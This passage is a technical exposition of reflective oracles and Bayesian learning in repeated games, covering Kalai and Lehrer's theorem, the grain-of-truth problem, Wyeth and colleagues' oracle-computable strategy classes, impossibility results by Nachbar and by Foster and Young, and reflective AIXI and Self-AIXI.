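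Writing down the number 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so the machine stays within its time limit. Repeating this gives it enough time to finish any program that halts. The oracle would then have to answer correctly about all halting programs, so no program could compute it.

To fix this, Appel forbids machines from gaining time through oracle calls. A C-reflective oracle must answer correctly about every probabilistic machine that halts with probability 1 within C steps and itself uses a C-reflective oracle. For an increasing function f, Appel's class contains the problems that a program can solve in f(n) steps with an f(n)-reflective oracle. Every machine in a chain of calls must keep its running time and the length of its queries within f(n).

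Appel argues that such an oracle exists because only finitely many queries have the permitted length, so the machines that query the oracle about each other have an equilibrium. If a machine exceeds the limits, the oracle may return any answer. A commenter on the post thought this proof was not quite rigorous but expected it to work.

We can use the finite game to prove that an oracle for time-limited machines is computable. If we stop every machine after C steps and count an unfinished run as output 0, each machine makes at most C calls, and each query has at most C symbols. The queries then form a finite, closed, bounded set, so the theorem gives an oracle for them, and a program can compute its answers. If queries are strings of bits, there are fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ of them, but even for C = 20 the game may have about 86 million players.

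Appel states two results about what these oracles can do, each allowing the time bound to grow by a constant factor c:

- **Memory.** A program with the oracle can solve in time c · f(n) any problem that an ordinary program can solve with f(n) units of memory, even if the ordinary program takes exponentially longer. Each machine simulates a few steps of the ordinary program, then queries the oracle about a machine that continues from the resulting state. The last machine finds the answer, and the oracle calls pass it back along the chain.
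- **Nondeterminism.** A nondeterministic machine accepts if at least one of its possible paths accepts. If f is itself computable in time proportional to f(n), a program with the oracle can determine in time c · f(n) whether a nondeterministic machine accepts within f(n) steps. It replaces the machine's choices with coin flips and asks whether the probability of accepting is above a tiny threshold. The threshold must be lower than the probability of any single path. If the two were equal and only one path accepted, the oracle could answer at random.

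The result about nondeterminism follows from the one about memory, because an ordinary program can try a nondeterministic machine's paths one after another, reusing the same memory. The nondeterminism result also has a separate proof that is simpler and needs only one oracle call.

Appel calls the work preliminary, says it took about two hours, and suggests it could lead to a reflective version of AIXItl, a model of an ideal agent whose programs are limited in length and running time. The commenter who questioned the existence proof also found the proof about memory unclear and asked for an upper bound on the power of the class. Another reader asked for formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

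The finite game gives a crude upper bound on the memory needed. It expresses the oracle's conditions as polynomial equations and inequalities whose total size is exponential in the time bound. In 1988 John Canny showed that memory polynomial in the size of such a system is enough to decide whether it has a solution. So if a program's answer is the same with every permitted oracle, an ordinary program can compute that answer using memory exponential in the time bound.

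## Players who learn about each other over time

A player who doesn't know its opponent's program has to infer the opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. Game theorists study this in repeated games, where the same players play the same game round after round and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. A strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every possible history of moves. A Bayesian player begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use. It updates its beliefs after each round and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

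### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can approach a Nash equilibrium even though none of them is looking for one. The theorem covers infinitely repeated games with finitely many players and actions, under these assumptions:

- Every player sees everyone's moves and knows its own payoffs, but it need not know the others' payoffs.
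- Each player treats the others' strategies as independent of one another.
- Each player plays a best response to its beliefs.
- Any event that has positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under every player's beliefs.

The last assumption holds if each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually play.

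A grain of truth makes forecasts accurate in the long run. If the opponent's true strategy has prior weight c, the player gives every sequence of the opponent's moves at least c times its true probability. Persistently wrong forecasts would eventually push the probability of the actual moves below that minimum. By a standard bound, the expected sum of the squared forecast errors over the infinite game is at most ln(1/c). If c is 1/1000, this limit is about 6.9.

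**Theorem (Kalai and Lehrer).** Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play is ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

This statement contains two approximations. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The term "ε-like" compares two distributions over infinite sequences of future moves, the actual one μ and the one ν that the equilibrium produces. There must be a set Q of sequences that has probability above 1 − ε under both, and every event A inside Q must satisfy

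(1 − ε) ν(A) ≤ μ(A) ≤ (1 + ε) ν(A).

The theorem is about the players' moves, and their strategies may still differ from the equilibrium. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each expects the other to answer a defection by defecting forever. Neither defects, so neither finds out whether the other would. If player 2 would forgive a defection, player 1 could gain by defecting, so player 1's strategy is not a best response to player 2's. Their moves are still the same as in the equilibrium where both threats are real. Leike and colleagues say that every player's strategy eventually becomes an ε-best response, which is more than the theorem proves.

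The theorem does not establish how long learning takes or which equilibrium the players approach, and it does not guarantee an exact equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must eventually resemble an exact equilibrium, and Levy (2015), in *Limits to rational learning*, showed that it can stay far from all of them.

### The grain-of-truth problem

The theorem assumes a grain of truth but doesn't show how players could get one. They need a class of strategies and a prior over it such that a best response to the prior is in the class. Otherwise, Bayesian players will use strategies that none of them considered possible. If the class contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium, the condition holds, but the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive weight.

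Kalai and Lehrer found a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategy gₜ cooperates until round t or until someone defects, and then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t, and g∞, which never defects first. A player who expects one of these strategies knows the opponent will defect forever after any defection, so the best response is to do the same. Before the first defection, the player only has to choose when to defect, ideally one round before the opponent does. The best response is therefore another gₜ, whatever the prior. The players either cooperate forever or reach a round after which both always defect.

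Leike and colleagues note that the class no longer contains every best response if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who may be facing tit for tat can have reason to cooperate again after a defection, which no gₜ does.

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a natural prior that fails in games like matching pennies. Each player believes that the other plays heads with a fixed but unknown probability. After updating, a player almost never finds heads and tails exactly equally good, so it plays one of them with certainty. Its choice changes from round to round as its estimate changes, so neither player has a fixed probability of heads, and each uses a strategy that the other's prior rules out.

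### Best responses within the class

Wyeth and colleagues fix a reflective oracle O and consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to O can compute. A single program can list all of these strategies, as with Eisenstat's list of functions, so a prior can give each one positive weight. The class includes every strategy that a program can compute without an oracle.

To show that the class contains best responses, we fix a player's beliefs about which strategies in the class the others use. These beliefs and the rules of the game determine the probability of each thing the player might see next. The value V(a) of an action a is the expected discounted reward if the player takes a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A program can estimate V(a) by looking ahead m rounds, averaging over the others' moves and taking the maximum over the player's own. Rewards lie between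 0 and 1, so the rounds after m can add at most their total discount weight, which shrinks to 0 as m grows.

The player cannot detect an exact tie from these estimates, because at any given accuracy two equal values look the same as two sufficiently close ones. The player therefore compares its actions by calling the oracle, as agents do in a single-round game, but the machine in the query uses estimates of V instead of one run of each world.

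A best response is therefore always in the class, but it may randomize between tied actions. Leike and colleagues point out that a deterministic best response also exists but is typically not oracle-computable. For example, programs generally can't follow the rule "play heads whenever the two actions are equally good", because they can't detect ties.

If the players know one another's programs, as in the single-round case, this construction already gives an equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues show that this equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the players' strategies are optimal even after histories that have probability 0.

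### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Players who don't know each other's programs need a forecast that gives weight to every strategy in the class. This forecast must be oracle-computable, or the best response to it might not be. In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor gave a simple method that works when the prior weights are computable and add up to 1. To forecast the next move after a history, the program draws a strategy at random from the prior and uses it to generate a move for each past round. If all these moves match the history, the program outputs the strategy's next move. Otherwise it draws again. The strategies that pass this test appear in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

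Priors that favour short programs often don't meet these conditions. A common choice gives each strategy the weight 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of its shortest description. A program can only approximate these weights from below, and they add up to less than 1.

Let π(h) be the probability that strategy π makes the player's moves in history h, given the other players' moves. Let W(h) be the sum of w_π π(h) over all strategies π in the class, where w_π is the weight of π. The natural forecast for action a is W(ha)/W(h), where ha is h followed by a. A program can approximate both W(ha) and W(h) from below, but raising the estimate of W(h) lowers the ratio. The program therefore has no way to approximate the ratio from below, which it would need to do to sample from the forecast.

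Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that divides by its own forecast. Let ζ be the strategy that the oracle produces by completing Q.

1. Q obtains its own source code.
2. Given a history h, Q estimates ζ(h) by querying the oracle about Q on shorter histories. It never runs itself.
3. Q outputs each action a with probability W(ha)/ζ(h), and otherwise runs forever.

**Theorem.** The strategy ζ is in the class, and ζ(h) ≥ w_π π(h) for every strategy π in the class and every history h.

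*Proof.* It is enough to show that ζ(h) ≥ W(h). For the empty history, ζ is 1 and W is the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. Now suppose the claim holds for h. The probabilities in step 3 add up to W(h)/ζ(h), which is at most 1, so Q can sample from them. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so ζ(ha) is at least ζ(h) · W(ha)/ζ(h) = W(ha). ∎

Suppose the only strategies are "always heads", with weight 1/2, and "always tails", with weight 1/4. In the first round, Q outputs heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. If the oracle divides the missing 1/4 evenly, ζ forecasts heads with probability 5/8. After one head, Q outputs heads again with probability (1/2)/(5/8) = 4/5. The forecast probability of two heads is therefore at least 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, the prior weight of "always heads".

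Wyeth and colleagues call ζ a dominant element of the class because it never falls below a fixed fraction of any member. The term is unrelated to dominant strategies in game theory.

### Bayesian players in a known game

Suppose every player believes that each opponent plays ζ, and uses O to play a best response. These best responses are in the class, so ζ contains a grain of truth about them.

**Theorem (Wyeth and colleagues).** If all players in a computable infinitely repeated game reason in this way with the same oracle, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a round after which play is ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium.

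Leike and colleagues suggested in 2016 that their class satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but they did not construct the class of strategies or prove that the conditions held. They also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues correct this claim by noting that ζ gives weight to all oracle-computable opponents, so a player can learn to predict a Bayesian opponent without knowing that it is Bayesian. Their paper also uses typed oracles to handle players with different actions.

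In repeated matching pennies, the theorem implies that the players' moves come close to fair coin flips. Let a win pay 1 and a loss 0, let each round count γ times as much as the one before, and scale total payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Either player can guarantee 1/2 by flipping a fair coin in every round, so in an ε-Nash equilibrium each receives between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. Suppose player 1 plays heads in the current round with probability 1/2 + d. Player 2 could play tails now and flip fair coins afterwards, for a total of 1/2 + (1 − γ)d. This can exceed player 2's equilibrium payoff by at most ε, so

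d ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

The same bound applies to tails and to player 2.

Bayesian players never have to randomize, but in this game they end up doing so. They randomize only when two actions have exactly the same value, so such ties must keep occurring.

A simplified example shows how the oracle produces them. Suppose the players care only about the current round. Player 2 gives a weight of 0.8 to player 1's true strategy, which plays heads with probability s, and the remaining strategies together give heads a probability of 0.7. Player 2 therefore forecasts heads with probability 0.8s + 0.14. If s were 1, this forecast would be 0.94 and player 2 would play tails. If player 1 also predicted well, it would expect tails and play tails, which contradicts s = 1. Setting s to 0 fails in the same way. At s = 0.45, the forecast is exactly 1/2, so player 2 is indifferent and can randomize too. Since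 player 1's strategy gets its answer from the oracle when there is a tie, a reflective oracle must make s equal to 0.45. As player 2 becomes more certain of player 1's strategy, s approaches 1/2.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar (1996) pointed out a potential conflict between prediction and optimization in repeated games, because learning to predict an opponent may require beliefs that exclude one's own best responses. His papers of 1997 and 2005 turned this into impossibility results. As Wyeth and colleagues restate them, in games such as matching pennies no class of strategies can satisfy all of these conditions:

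- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: the class remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Purity: for some ε > 0 and every strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the first strategy gives probability above ε.
- Consistency: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

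The oracle-computable strategies violate purity. To prove this for two actions, Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy D from a list T₁, T₂, T₃, … of all programs. In round t, D queries the oracle about whether Tₜ would now play heads with probability greater than 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears on the list as some Tₜ, so in round t it takes an action that D gives probability 0. D is also on the list, as some Tₖ, so in round k its query is about its own move and it flips a fair coin, like the liar machine.

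The purity condition reflects the idea that a player who considers a random strategy possible should also consider a fixed plan with the same possible moves. Dropping it loses fairly little, because the class already contains every fixed plan an ordinary program can carry out and lacks only those that no program with the oracle can follow. But this excludes some rational players. For example, two players who always break ties in favour of heads could each be playing a best response to ζ, but they would never randomize, and the convergence theorem does not cover them.

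### Foster and Young's impossibility result

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young make no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn from past moves. They consider games such as matching pennies, and before the first round they add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. Each player knows only its own payoffs. If the possible amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts tends to 0. The published abstract says that forecasts differ substantially from the truth "a positive fraction of the time", whereas the preprint says this happens in almost every period.

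For players who care only about the current round, the argument is short and goes back to James Jordan in 1993. Suppose player 1 receives 1 + θ for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. If it expects heads with probability q, playing heads is worth q(1 + θ) and playing tails is worth 1 − q. It is therefore indifferent only if

q = 1 / (2 + θ).

There are countably many finite histories, so player 1 can make at most countably many forecasts. If θ comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts satisfies the equation is 0, so with probability 1, player 1 never randomizes. For the same reason as with deterministic players in matching pennies, at least one of the two players must then make a bad forecast in every round. Foster and Young's main contribution is to extend this result to players who plan ahead.

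Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and every member has positive weight, so the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers. They also reply that the oracle determines how programs that may not halt are completed, so it can influence the forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

The first reply covers only computable payoffs, which form a countable set, so a continuous distribution gives them probability 0. Convergence therefore holds only for the exceptional payoffs that Foster and Young's theorem allows. This limitation matters less if the players are programs, which cannot store an arbitrary real number as a payoff.

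The second reply does not extend convergence to other payoffs. Once we fix the oracle and the priors, each history determines a forecast, and Jordan's counting argument applies. For any given θ, some reflective oracle makes θ computable, but if we choose the oracle after θ, the forecasts can depend on θ. Foster and Young rule this out because the players' beliefs must not reflect payoffs they have not observed.

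The counting argument also shows that learning can be very slow when the payoffs are computable. Only finitely many histories are possible before round T, so player 1 can be indifferent before then for only finitely many values of θ. For every other small θ, at least one player's forecast is wrong by about 1/2 or more in every round before T. With the oracle, players who care only about the current round eventually make accurate forecasts for every computable θ, but any fixed number of rounds is enough for only finitely many values of θ.

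### Reflective AIXI and unknown games

The players may also have to learn the rules of the game. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a prior weight on every computable environment, with higher weights for shorter programs. It updates these weights from what it observes, a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI agent.

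Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor addressed this by replacing ordinary programs with machines that use a reflective oracle. Their reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI are oracle machines, so the environments they consider can contain other agents like them. In 2015 they stated without proof that a program with the oracle can compute optimal strategies for these environments, and Leike and colleagues proved it. This holds for every prior that a program can approximate from below, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also shows. Each of these agents therefore has a grain of truth, even if the others are equally powerful.

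But a grain of truth is not enough when the game is unknown. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Agent 1 repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever, and agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds, but it would win them all by always playing heads. Agent 2 could also win every round by doing the opposite of agent 1.

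Both agents nevertheless act optimally given their beliefs. Each starts with a dogmatic prior, which assigns a very high probability to environments where any departure from its current strategy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Neither agent risks departing, so neither gets evidence against its belief. This cannot happen in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, because every player knows the reward for each combination of moves.

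Thompson sampling makes agents explore more. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal strategy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which only a small fraction of the total discount weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, it is 44 rounds. The agent gradually reduces the fraction toward 0, so it follows later strategies for longer.

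**Theorem (Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues).** Suppose every player uses Thompson sampling over the environments computable with a shared reflective oracle. Then, in every computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

The game need not repeat the same situation, and the players need not know that they have opponents. With a suitable choice of oracle, the strategies are also limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues add a condition missing from the 2016 paper: the prior weights must sum to 1, and a program with the oracle must be able to compute them to any accuracy. Otherwise, the agent may fail to draw an environment, and Thompson sampling does not specify what it should do in that case.

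This theorem describes the players' actual strategies, whereas the theorem for known games describes only their moves. However, it does not guarantee a round after which every strategy remains an ε-best response. The players may also never learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so the result need not be subgame perfect.

A best response here is a strategy that does as well as possible from the player's current position, however bad that position is. If a player explores an action that reduces all its future rewards to 0, every later strategy is a best response.

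### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions. AIXI calculates the value of an action by assuming it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead uses its forecast, ζ, for the later steps and chooses only the current action to maximize expected reward. It can therefore estimate values by averaging over likely futures, without searching for the best plan.

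This approach needs a grain of truth about the agent itself. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's strategy belongs to the class that ζ covers, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of oracle-computable strategies works. The argument is the same as for best responses, since a program can estimate the value of each action and use the oracle to settle ties. This gives the agent consistent beliefs about its own behaviour, but does not prove that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI. The earlier convergence argument also requires the agent to behave reasonably after histories it would not produce, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any particular class of strategies and environments.

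*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the agent and its environment in one hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a universe, a program that generates the agent's actions and observations. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth, for a class that contains every computable universe. Each agent's forecasts then converge to the truth, even while the other agents are still learning.

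Kalai and Lehrer's players treat one another's strategies as independent. By contrast, the paper proves that under a prior favouring short programs, an agent's strategy always carries information about its environment. Suppose a strategy takes 100 bits to write down. Describing a universe with two unrelated strategies of this length takes about 200 bits, but describing one with two copies of the same strategy takes little more than 100. The prior therefore makes the two copies roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as any particular unrelated pair. Because of this correlation, the agents approach subjective embedded equilibria, which need not be Nash equilibria.

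The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which agents respond optimally to how similar they really are. Its convergence theorem covers only the subjective version, where an agent's beliefs about this similarity may be wrong. For example, an agent that always cooperates never tests its belief that if it defected, the other agent would too.
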